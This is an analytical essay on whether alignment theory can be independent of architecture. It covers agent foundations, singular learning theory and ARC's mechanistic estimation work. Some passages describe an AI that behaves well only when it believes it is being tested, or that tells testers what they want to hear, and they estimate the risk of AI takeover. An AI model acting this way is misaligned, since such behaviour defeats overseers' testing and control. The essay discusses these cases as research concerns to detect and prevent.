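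Wentworth has a more definite result for physical systems. His 2025 update to *The Plan* describes gas molecules bouncing around in a box. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an observer who knew the velocities to twenty decimal places would lose track after about twenty collisions. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume do not change, so after a short time these three numbers contain everything useful for prediction. This is equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. The example is a good reason to expect different minds to describe a gas with the same variables, but it provides no evidence that a theory can describe their goals in the same way.

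### Successors of another kind

Suppose that nobody needs a general theory to align the first very capable AI, because it is a neural network and researchers have learned to align those. A commenter on *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a post that recommends studying neural networks instead of agents in general, guesses at how agent foundations researchers would reply:

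1. The smartest thing in the world is now an aligned neural network.
2. This network can build something smarter that works differently.
3. Preventing that step would be as hard as halting AI development today.
4. Human values must therefore survive a second change of architecture, and a method that works only for the first network cannot ensure this.

The commenter's examples of successors include a hand-coded search program, a transformer trained with the human brain's learning rule, and 60,000 simulated copies of Barack Obama wired together.

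In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski studies a formal version of this problem by asking when an agent that can modify its successor, often its own future self, will keep a given property. A set of properties "tiles" if agents that have it never make changes that would remove it. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reference page, explains that Löb's theorem limits how far an agent can trust its successor.

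Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, it must prove for each action that "if the axioms prove this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove such a statement only if they already prove that the action is safe. So the first agent would have to check every action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

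This result holds for proof-based agents on any hardware, but no existing AI makes decisions this way. Wentworth criticises MIRI's work on tiling for the same reason in *The Plan*, saying that its setup suits one special kind of AI and would be an odd way to study how bacteria reproduce.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* informally answers the succession argument. It proposes that each generation of AI needs to align only a slightly more capable successor, and may be better than humans at interpreting another AI's thinking. The process could therefore continue without any system having to align one vastly smarter than itself. This answer requires only that the AI of the time find some method for each new architecture. The succession argument does not rule that out, so it does not show that humans must have a universal method now.

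But small steps can still be unsafe. If each generation had a 99% chance of preserving its values, the chance of preserving them through fifty generations would be about 61%. People would also have to judge whether the AI's new alignment methods were sound. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* (2023) that human understanding is the main limit on how well people can delegate alignment research to AI. If he is right, some theory would be valuable even to people who expect AIs to do most of the research.

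### Theory before experiments

Altair is not running any experiments. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, he expects them to be deadly by default, and he does not think current models show the phenomenon. A comment on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* adds that useful experiments on a superintelligence would probably be impossible even after someone built one.

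Altair also believes that he already has enough data. A chemist could not deduce the properties of matter from everyday observations alone, because those observations fit many possible laws. In AI, he argues, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms they wrote, but have not worked out the consequences. For example, they do not know what fraction of AI systems would seek resources and power as a means to whatever else they want.

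Altair also mentions nuclear physicists, who got their first reactors mostly right on the first try. But Enrico Fermi's group measured how neutrons behaved in a series of smaller test piles before starting the first reactor in 1942, so this precedent supports combining theory with experiments.

In the comments on *Agent foundations*, Altair explained that he had been describing only his current work. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality, and he wanted a theory that makes "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". After more than three years he did not have one, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

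This is hard to reconcile with his statement that current models do not show the phenomenon. If his theory predicts something about current models, experiments on them can refute it. Otherwise, nobody can check it until powerful agents arrive. Perhaps he means that current models are a poor place to discover the theory but a reasonable place to test it.

Another commenter had already used ideal induction, a mathematical account of perfect learning, to predict that language models without extra training would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random computer programs. The experimental results apparently matched this prediction. However, the commenter called the connection "very loose", and it concerns prediction, so it does not test a theory of goals.

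### Richard Ngo's change of view

In 2018, Richard Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI, criticised an outlook he called "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which has a precise equation, with evolutionary fitness, which is just as important in its field but has no such equation. Biologists cannot write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to resemble momentum. They find it natural to think that a simple, powerful theory of intelligence exists, that there is one ideal decision theory, and that advanced AI will very probably be an agent.

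Ngo did not claim that these ideas were false, but he thought intelligence was more like fitness, because both human minds and neural networks are messy. He also doubted that the limiting case of infinite intelligence would tell researchers much about the first dangerous AIs, and his scepticism about agent foundations followed closely from that doubt.

In a comment on *Agent foundations*, he writes that his position has since shifted "dramatically" and that he now basically endorses something very close to the outlook he had criticised. He would even treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. More recently, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo described the principles of agency as "scale-free", meaning that the same principles apply to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. On this view, evidence from economics and politics can improve alignment research, and vice versa.

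Ngo thinks that expected utility theory handles conflict inside an agent badly, so his new view does not vindicate the older theories. He wants to model agents as coalitions of smaller agents. Wentworth's market is roughly this kind of agent, since it has no utility function of its own and its behaviour depends on which traders are rich. Ngo expects a general theory because he sees similarities between agents of different sizes, but he has only sketched the theory.

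### What the arguments establish

If the arguments about optimisation and succession are sound, a theory of agency that held for any system would be very valuable. A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, compares such a theory to expected utility theory, which changed how many people think about decisions. They believe that solving agent foundations would have left MIRI much less confused about strategy, even before anyone had built an aligned AI. The precedents from computation and physics make a general theory of agency more plausible, but they cannot show that one is possible.

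Nobody has yet found a theory of agency that holds for any system. In the first version of *The Plan*, from December 2021, Wentworth expected the field to have a general roadmap and a set of tools within about five years. In his 2025 update, he called natural latents a major foothold on the problem of abstraction, but he and his collaborator were still looking for the next one and did not know what it would look like.

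## The case that these programmes are robust only because they touch no real system

Critics argue that a theory can survive every change of architecture by making no claim that any architecture could contradict, just as a forecast of "rain or no rain" is right every day. A more charitable explanation is that researchers may have failed to find a general theory of agency because the problem is hard.

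The fullest version of this charge is in a long anonymous comment on Altair's essay *Agent foundations*. The commenter, who does not work on AI safety, calls the field's models "woefully underpowered for the Wicked Problems they must solve" and finds it suspicious that they supposedly apply to any architecture, algorithms or training data. The charge combines four complaints, some of which could be true without the others: that researchers get no feedback, that they generalise from a few famous successes, that they have chosen a subject they cannot test, and that they assume agency is as easy to formalise as computation.

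### Theory without feedback

The commenter argues that for every mathematical model that captures something important about a complex system, a huge number of similar models do not. The bad models can be just as elegant, and their theorems just as correct. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from some assumptions, but it gives no evidence that anything in the world meets them. Someone who never checks whether the assumptions hold could therefore keep proving theorems about the wrong model.

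Altair's defence was that powerful agents do not exist yet. The commenter replies that scientists often look for things nobody has produced, such as a room-temperature superconductor, and run experiments along the way. Partly agentic systems are also available now, in humans and in AI models that anyone can query cheaply. If a theory of agency predicts nothing about either, it is hard to see why it would fit the first dangerous AI. The commenter quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of improvised parts with no clearly separate goal. If Soares is right, a theory that covers only tidy agents will fail when people need it, because it will not describe those first minds.

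*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) makes a milder version of the complaint. It accepts that only theory is general enough to extend alignment methods to systems nobody has built, but argues from the history of science that theories need a large base of evidence and constant contact with practice. It recommends deliberately producing the feared behaviour in current models, for example by creating deceptive models or "mesa-optimisers" (trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach some goal). Researchers could then measure these models and build a general theory from the results.

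A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* had raised this complaint in a talk at a university in Tokyo, asking whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory when it computes an answer and how Gemini updates its beliefs. Mathematics that covers every agent should help to answer such questions. But most of the attempts the commenter had seen consisted of asking models what they would do in a thought experiment, which requires no mathematical theory of agency. The commenter would welcome either a successful application or an explanation of why the mathematics does not help.

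The main reply to this argument is that concepts often come long before tests. In the comments on *Agent foundations*, a LessWrong user called aysja lists examples including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. The list also includes Erwin Schrödinger's 1944 suggestion that the hereditary material must be an "aperiodic crystal", which came nine years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Another example is Rolf Landauer's 1961 argument that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and physicists first tested the limit directly in 2012.

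The anonymous commenter answered that these ideas became reliable only because scientists later tested them, corrected them and rejected their rivals. The physicists on the list also had a firmer starting point. Landauer reasoned from thermodynamics, which a century of measurements supported, and Schrödinger drew on experiments in which X-rays caused mutations. Agent foundations has no theory of goals and beliefs that is as well supported. The examples still show that the lack of a test today is weak evidence against an idea.

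Altair replies that he does not yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so for now "there's not really anything to check". This is a fair defence of an unfinished theory, but it does not cover results that others finished years ago, such as functional decision theory, which MIRI researchers set out in 2017.

Some feedback has reached the field, though. The anonymous commenter mentions that Wentworth once tried to get quickly from his theory to a practical product and failed. He also searched unsuccessfully for a model of the world inside a bacterium. These failures are evidence that either the theory or the route from theory to practice was wrong, but they don't show which. Someone who tries to apply this kind of theory can therefore find out that something is wrong.

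### The mathematics that people forget

Defenders of theory often point to mathematics that turned out to describe the world. The physicist Eugene Wigner wrote a 1960 essay about how unreasonably often this happens. According to one story, someone asked Einstein what he would have done if Arthur Eddington's observations of the 1919 eclipse had contradicted general relativity. Einstein said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

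The anonymous commenter objects that people remember such cases because they are unusual. Most pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and few people tell stories about physicists who were just as confident but wrong. Johannes Kepler, for example, believed in 1596 that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, explained the spacing of the six planets then known. The idea was beautiful but wrong, and he later found the true shape of the orbits from Tycho Brahe's measurements.

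The commenter adds that nearly all the success stories come from physics. In an exchange that the comment quotes, Ngo imagines sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors studying which startups succeed. People who look for elegant equations in such fields may do worse than people who just try things. (Ngo wrote this before he changed his mind.)

In reply, aysja argues that most experiments are forgotten too, and that judging theory by its low success rate ignores how much the successes are worth. If only one theoretical framework in a thousand works, but that one is worth ten thousand ordinary experiments, then the average framework is worth ten experiments. The anonymous commenter doesn't accept that forgotten experiments are like unused theorems, because an experiment that refutes a prediction removes a theory from consideration even if nobody remembers it, while an unused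 theorem doesn't rule anything out.

Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. The calculation is a good reason to let people try many frameworks. But a developer has to rely on a particular framework to align an AI, and in this example 999 out of 1,000 are wrong. The value of the one that works doesn't help a developer who can't tell which it is. Selection therefore gives no reason to think that a given result is false, but it is a good reason not to trust one just because it is elegant and general.

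### The comparison with string theory

String theory describes elementary particles as vibrations of tiny strings. Physicists expect its most distinctive effects at the Planck energy, roughly 10¹⁵ times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Critics such as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder complain that this puts the theory out of reach of experiments.

Nate Showell, another commenter on Altair's essay, thinks agent foundations has the same problem. Its subject is idealised superintelligence, which nobody can observe, and Showell says researchers use humans and existing AI mainly as cases to fit their models to after the fact. Showell also rejects the comparison with early computer science, because its theorists could expect people to experiment on real computers one day.

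Altair called this a misconception, saying that he studies agency in general and wants testable predictions. Showell replied that the complaint was about the method of reasoning about extremely intelligent systems to learn about agents, and asked to see the predictions. Altair denied that he used this method, or that most of the work by Demski, Ngo, Wentworth and others did. But the commenter who gave the talk in Tokyo has the impression that most of the field's research programmes go back to ideas from around 2014 about aligning idealised agents similar to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power.

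The comparison is unfair to work that starts from markets and bacteria, which anyone can observe. It fits theories of agents with unlimited computing power much better. Even these could become testable if someone proved how their conclusions change as computing power falls to a realistic level. Without such a proof, a prediction that fails on a real system may only mean that the system had too little computing power for the theory to apply.

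The string theorists' position is also less simple than Showell suggests. Mitchell Porter points out in the same thread that many versions of string theory contain the known particles. The test is whether a version also gives the right masses and interaction strengths, which physicists have already measured, but calculating what each version predicts is very hard. Agent foundations may have a similar difficulty. One commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* proposes analysing a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its design and training procedure are public. Data about such a model are plentiful, but researchers lack a way to calculate from the theory what they should find in it.

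### Whether computation is an exception

Altair's case relies on an analogy between agency and computation, an everyday idea that turned out to have a precise and very general theory. The anonymous commenter thinks computation may be almost the only intuitive concept with such a theory, and quotes the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who doubts that words such as "metaphilosophy" or "consciousness" refer to anything definite enough to have one correct account. The analogy assumes that agency has a theory of this kind, which is what Altair needs to show.

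Mateusz Bagiński, who mostly liked Altair's essay, suggests that agency could turn out to resemble what complex systems researchers study. Those researchers can prove some interesting theorems, but they also have to observe and simulate, and they often learn what to explain from a surprising observation. His example is Kleiber's law, Max Kleiber's finding in the 1930s that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the ¾ power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Nobody was looking for a derivation of this law before Kleiber had his data. Decades later, Geoffrey West and colleagues proposed one based on the geometry of the networks that distribute resources through the body.

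Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, compares agency with biological life in *We are confused about agency* (2026). All living things are subject to evolution and thermodynamics and share much else, but they use many different mechanisms. Wyeth thinks expected utility theory works well for ideal agents but sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. There may just be different theories for different aspects of agency.

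Probability, information and logical proof, like computation, were intuitive ideas before they had exact theories, and several of them are on aysja's list. So the commenter's "one-off" is too strong, although nobody knows what share of intuitive concepts can be formalised like this, or whether agency is one of them.

Some replies to Wyeth are more ambitious. One commenter treats the flaws in expected utility theory as clues that a better theory exists, much as problems in older physics led to relativity. The commenter adds that a theory of agents with limited computing power should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limit rises. Wyeth answers, and this seems right, that any clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition does not show such a theory exists. Another commenter observes that people could have made Wyeth's argument about biology before Darwin, when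 naturalists had many useful concepts but lacked the central one. This is a good reason not to be confident that agency has no unifying theory, but it is not positive evidence for one.

Even the theory of computation is less helpful for real AI than the analogy suggests. A commenter on *Paradigms for computation* notes that the Turing machine is only one of several ways to understand computation, and that the error bounds from computational learning theory are vacuous for realistic machine learning. A simple bound shows what "vacuous" means. Suppose a learner picks one of N possible models after seeing m examples, drawn independently from the same source as the data it will meet later. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most

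√((ln N + ln 20) / 2m).

A small network with a million weights of 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 11.1 million. With 60,000 training examples, the bound is about 9.6, or 960 percentage points. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so the theorem holds for this network but rules out no error rate. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points would take about 550 million examples. The commenter guesses that the main cause is the immaturity of complexity theory, where researchers can prove little of what they believe.

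### Numbers and houses

Many people would conclude from these objections that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of LessWrong posts, Fernand0 calls this "a meaningless valley of compromise". If agency has a self-contained theory, a network of concepts and proofs like computability theory, then experiments are not part of it, just as building a computer puts computability theory into practice without improving it. If agency has no such theory, the field has no subject of its own, and experimenters should work on whatever replaces it.

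Which of these is true depends on how much is left of agency once researchers ignore the differences between particular agents. Fernand0 contrasts numbers with houses. Arithmetic can ignore what is being counted. Seven is prime whether it counts apples or bricks, since seven of either never form a complete rectangle with more than one row. But an architect who ignores what houses are made of, where they stand and who lives in them can prove hardly anything about them. Even working out whether a roof will hold requires knowing what it is made of and how much snow will fall on it.

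Fernand0 thinks that if agency is like a house, the field might be treating several separate questions as one. Someone in the early 1800s would have made the same mistake by looking for a single theory of the blue of a gemstone, the blue of the sky and blue as a symbol of death in Romantic literature. Agency might instead make sense only within a larger theory, in which case every revision of that theory would change what "agent" means.

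A follow-up post, *Bunk in AF*, explains why the compromise sounds so reasonable. Alice thinks a pure theory of agency is possible, and Bob doesn't. Both agree that agent foundations contains a lot of worthless theory and that some of it would be more valuable with evidence behind it. But Alice expects failed attempts in any young field and would move the parts that need evidence somewhere else. Bob thinks the worthless theory is typical of the field and wants to rescue what he can. Neither believes that agent foundations itself needs more grounding.

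Fernand0's dilemma is exhaustive as a claim about future textbooks, which will either contain a self-contained theory of agency or not. But it does not follow that researchers can find or choose such a theory without evidence. Euclidean geometry and the geometries of curved space are all self-contained, and physicists could find out only by measurement which of them describes the space we live in. Fernand0 accepts that evidence might show which parts of the field are worth pursuing, but counts this as work outside the field. That may be a sensible boundary, but a developer choosing between two consistent theories of agency still needs the evidence.

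A theory can also be general and still need measurements every time someone uses it. According to Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, a gene for helping relatives spreads when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so help that costs one offspring must bring the sibling more than two. The inequality is the same for ants and birds, but it predicts nothing about either until a biologist estimates the costs and benefits. A theory of agency could be like this, with theorems that hold across architectures and quantities that researchers must measure in each system. Fernand0 mentions something close to this possibility in a footnote, where a general theory of agents exists but is not enough to solve alignment. It is a perfectly coherent middle position,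 and Wyeth's comparison with life points the same way.

Fernand0's own account of computation also allows for it. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a post Fernand0 is still revising, describes four levels at which people can define computation: what a Turing machine can compute, how hard different problems are, what is practical to compute in our universe, and what a real computer does. One claim at the third level is that only problems solvable in polynomial time are practical, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This claim is very general, but Fernand0 counts it as a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. Fernand0 then suggests asking how different a universe could be with a given alignment strategy still working in it. That question has many more possible answers than "self-contained theory" and "no theory".

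According to the post, to settle the matter against agent foundations, critics would also have to list every level at which someone could define agency and show that each definition contains too little to prove what alignment needs. Nobody has done this, so at present the case against the field is that people have tried and not succeeded.

One reader of the original dilemma objected, more practically, that a theory may need no evidence to be valid, but to solve a problem it has to describe the examples of it that exist today. Someone replied in the thread that this would be ideal but might not be necessary. Chemists can make a container for a substance they cannot fully analyse. People might similarly use simple, powerful agents they understand to protect themselves from complicated ones they do not, though someone would still have to build the simple agents.

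### Different failures, different remedies

"It touches no real system" can describe at least three different failures, and doing more experiments is not the remedy for all of them.

| What has failed | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability: real systems do not meet the assumptions | Löb's theorem limits agents that act only on proofs, and no existing AI works this way | Prove the result from weaker assumptions, or build a system that meets the existing ones |
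| Identification: nobody can find the theory's objects in the system | Nobody can say whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory | Invent a way to measure the objects, and try it first on systems where the answer is known |
| Content: the result rules out nothing that matters | The error of a network can rise by at most 960 percentage points | Prove a stronger theorem |

The complaint about feedback is usually about identification. Nobody can test a claim about an AI's goals without some way to find them, even when the claim is precise and the AI is available to study. The string-theory comparison is about applicability, since the charge is that the theorems cover only ideal agents. The worry that computation is an exception concerns the trade-off between scope and content. If agency is more like a house than like computation, a theorem that covers every agent will have almost no content,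 and researchers should choose a narrower class. The selection argument is a reason to think an untested result is less likely to meet the other requirements, but it doesn't identify a particular defect in any result.

Treating these as a single failure leads to bad advice. Experiments on the small network would confirm the 960-point bound every time without making it more useful, and a stronger theorem about proof-based agents would still not apply to a language model.

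Building a system to fit the assumptions is a real option because, as Wyeth remarks, designing something that works predictably is often easier than checking an arbitrary thing that someone else made. But this gives up much of the theory's appeal, since a theorem that holds only for specially built agents protects people only if developers agree to build them that way.

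## The case for assuming trained neural networks and little else

Theorists can also study only the kinds of systems developers already build. Nearly all of these are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* recommends assuming this and little else. The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's prediction that the shallow habits that make an AI behave well will stop working once it becomes much more capable. The post considers this unlikely, but accepts that methods found by trial and error could fail this way, and discusses which kind of theory would help.

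### How much to assume

Each assumption about future AI makes research easier but increases the risk that its results won't apply. Any theorem about agents in general also holds for agents that are neural networks. Assuming neural networks allows researchers to prove further theorems, but these are useless if the AI that matters turns out to be something else. According to the post, researchers assume too much if they expect future AI to resemble the language models of 2023, and too little if they expect only some sort of agent.

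A rough calculation shows the appeal of assuming trained neural networks and little else. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first dangerous AI will be a trained neural network. A programme that assumes this gives up a tenth of its expected value, so the assumption is worthwhile if it makes a useful result more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely. If the chance were only 50%, the assumption would have to make a useful result more than twice as likely. Even that is a modest requirement, given how few usable results agent foundations has produced. However, the calculation treats a useful result as equally valuable whether or not it applies only to neural networks. Anyone who expects aligned networks to build successors of another kind will give extra weight to results that also cover those successors.

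Assuming that future AI will be an "agent" is also contentious, because people disagree about whether it will maximise anything like a utility function. The post argues that "neural network" may be the safer assumption because it describes how a system is built rather than how it behaves. Christiano thinks his 2016 sketch of a large network with memory and attention, written before transformers existed, is a good description of AI in 2026. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

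Assuming gradient descent also draws attention to the neglected problem of how an AI acquires its goals. Early work on agent foundations was mostly about which utility function an AI should have, as though someone could simply write it in. Developers who train a network can choose only its design, data and rewards, and the network may learn a goal that none of them intended. Many solutions fit the training data, so preventing this requires knowing which ones networks tend to find. Research on networks could establish that but, as the post concedes, not what the ideal utility function is.

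The post's examples of progress are suggestive but not settled. Researchers in Max Tegmark's laboratory found evidence that networks learn a series of separate skills, the most useful ones first. If so, a sudden late jump from some small "core of intelligence" is unlikely, because a skill that small and useful would have appeared early. Work on the "lottery ticket hypothesis" found that one can train an image network, keep about a fifth of its connections, reset them to their starting values and retrain them to nearly the same performance. Other researchers dispute what these findings mean, but they can do so by running experiments on existing networks, an option critics say agent foundations lacks.

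### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability for every setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data, producing the posterior.

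The posterior probability of a region of settings depends on a quantity called its free energy, F. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. For n examples, with n large, Watanabe proved that

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

leaving out terms that grow more slowly. L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The number λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly good settings become scarce as one demands a better fit. If one keeps only the settings whose loss is within ε of the best, their volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. A small λ therefore means that a great many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

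A tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the right output is always zero. Its excess loss is (ab)², up to a constant, so it is perfect whenever either weight is zero. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the settings with an excess loss below 0.0001 fill about 5.6% of the square. For a model whose excess loss is a² + b², only one setting is perfect, and the settings with a loss below that threshold fill about 0.008% of the same square. The first model has λ = ½ and the second has λ = 1. In a model without redundancy, λ is always half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be far smaller.

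The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts as data accumulate. Suppose one region has λ = 10, and another has λ = 50 but a loss 0.01 lower. The Bayesian learner favours the simpler region until 0.01n exceeds 40 log n, at about 43,000 examples. It then switches to the more accurate region, and its behaviour may change abruptly.

This could matter a great deal for safety. Suppose a network could pass every test either by being honest or by working out what the testers want to hear. Both solutions then have the same loss, so the formula favours the one with the smaller λ, by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ. With a million examples and a difference of 2, the factor is 10¹². The theory doesn't imply that honesty has the smaller λ, so somebody would have to find the two regions and measure λ in each.

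Watanabe proved the formula for a fixed model as the number of examples grows without limit. The examples must come independently from one source, and the prior must give some probability to the neighbourhood of the best settings. The loss must be an analytic function of the weights, so a power series reproduces it exactly near any setting. A more technical condition limits how much the loss difference between a setting and the best one varies from example to example. This last condition holds automatically when the model can represent the true pattern.

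Ordinary training meets these conditions only in part. The popular ReLU activation function has a corner, which makes the loss non-analytic, though many language models use smooth functions that avoid this problem. Passages of text are not independent, and in reinforcement learning the network's behaviour determines which data it sees next. There may also be too few examples, relative to the number of weights, for the limit to be a good approximation. Most seriously, gradient descent does not perform Bayesian inference. It follows one path from one starting point and can stop in a region that holds almost none of the posterior. The formula gives no bound on the resulting error.

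Researchers have partly avoided this problem by measuring λ near the weights that training reached. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues published a method that starts from the trained weights, takes small noisy steps while being pulled back towards them, and records how much the loss rises. They checked it on networks without activation functions, for which the exact λ is known, and then applied it to image networks and transformers. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues later used such measurements to divide the training of small transformers into stages. The theorem does not establish whether a local λ predicts what gradient descent will do next, so that has to be tested by experiment.

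The theory thus depends more on the training method than on the architecture. Watanabe's formula has no terms for layers or attention, and it covers many statistical models that are not networks. The architecture enters the formula through λ, which researchers have to measure for each system, as a biologist has to measure costs and benefits to use Hamilton's rule.

### ARC and mechanistic explanation

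Christiano's organisation, ARC, tries to explain what a particular network does, whichever solution training found. It wants to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic, even if the network never does so in testing.

Testers usually run a network on a sample of inputs and count the failures. If it fails once in 10¹⁸ inputs, they will need about 10¹⁸ samples to notice. But suppose someone looks inside the network and finds that a failure requires three independent faults to coincide, each with a chance of about one in a million. Roughly three million samples are enough to measure those three chances, and multiplying them gives about 10⁻¹⁸. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses this example to show how knowledge of a network's structure can replace an impractical amount of testing.

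ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from how the network computes, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. A statistician would infer that it nearly always outputs 1, but a mechanistic estimate would include those hundred outputs and not extrapolate to other inputs without an explanation for the pattern. This caution suits an AI that behaves well only when it believes people are testing it, since its other behaviour would not resemble the tests. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and relies on its researchers' judgement about particular cases.

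ARC imagines an explanation as a formal object that an algorithm reads to produce the estimate. People don't need to understand this object, which may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. Most other research on interpreting networks aims for a partial explanation that a person can follow.

ARC's reason for expecting such explanations is the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle: when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would look for a cause. A trained network that performs far better than a random one is a similar coincidence, so on this view its weights must contain a reason.

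ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. The expected number of such cases is therefore about a thousand, and the chance of finding none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable hint of reasonable length, while for 99% of random circuits, no hint would make it accept.

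The 99% is essential because the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if the checker had to be right about every circuit. Most complexity theorists think that statement, which is about the existence of short proofs, is false. ARC asks only for a hint that makes the coincidence unsurprising, which is weaker than a proof.

ARC sets out what it wants from an explanation in a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. For every architecture, there should be an estimator that works for all settings of the weights, given a suitable explanation about as long as the list of weights. In roughly the time it takes to run the network on 1/ε² samples, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error that sampling would achieve. An explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the answer, so ARC requires it to help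 with questions drawn at random from a large family.

As stated, the principle gives each architecture its own estimator. ARC also considers the case where the "architecture" is a universal computer with a time limit, so that one estimator must handle every program. Since a network of any design can be written as a program, this estimator would cover all of them, taking the description of the architecture as part of its input. Solving this case would give ARC a fully architecture-independent method, but ARC is far from solving it.

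### Christiano's two bets

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he described its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network by gradient descent. He gives the second bet less than even odds. ARC hopes that a search similar to gradient descent can find the explanation.

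Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that nobody could use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He gave this definition after another researcher objected that it made little sense to ask whether current methods would scale, because they do not align even current models. Christiano also thinks that developers could lose control even if the methods work, by using them badly.

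He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are one person's guesses about his own organisation. But he says that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, much sooner than in most theoretical alignment programmes.

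### What ARC assumes of computation, and of networks

The first bet is about computation in general, so if it is right, it will hold for any architecture. Some evidence comes from problems that do not involve neural networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on random logical formulas, random matrix permanents (relatives of the determinant that are very hard to compute), and the region where many random half-spaces overlap. However, these problems are all random and have little structure to explain.

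The second bet is on systems produced by a search that people can observe. ARC's practical version of the principle pairs each training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that follows the training run and takes about as long, roughly doubling the total computation. ARC believes the explainer needs to follow training because most cryptographers think someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that inspecting the finished code is hopeless. If an adversary had scrambled a network's weights in this way, no explainer could succeed from the weights alone. In principle, evolutionary search would meet the requirement as well as gradient descent, but a network whose training nobody recorded would not.

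A network trained on human text raises a further difficulty, because some of its behaviour reflects facts about the world that no analysis of the network could derive. "Obama" often follows "Barack", and an explanation of the network has to take that as given. A former ARC researcher worried that an explainer might also take "this model behaves well when asked" as given, which could conceal deception. Christiano replies that ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess network's chances. ARC would use samples only to learn facts about the data, and it would prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply is reasonable, but ARC has hardly begun to work on real data, so nobody knows whether the two kinds of fact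 can be separated this way in practice.

### ARC's results so far

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports ARC's main result to date. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is the most basic kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to every result. The task is to use a particular MLP's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs that follow a bell curve.

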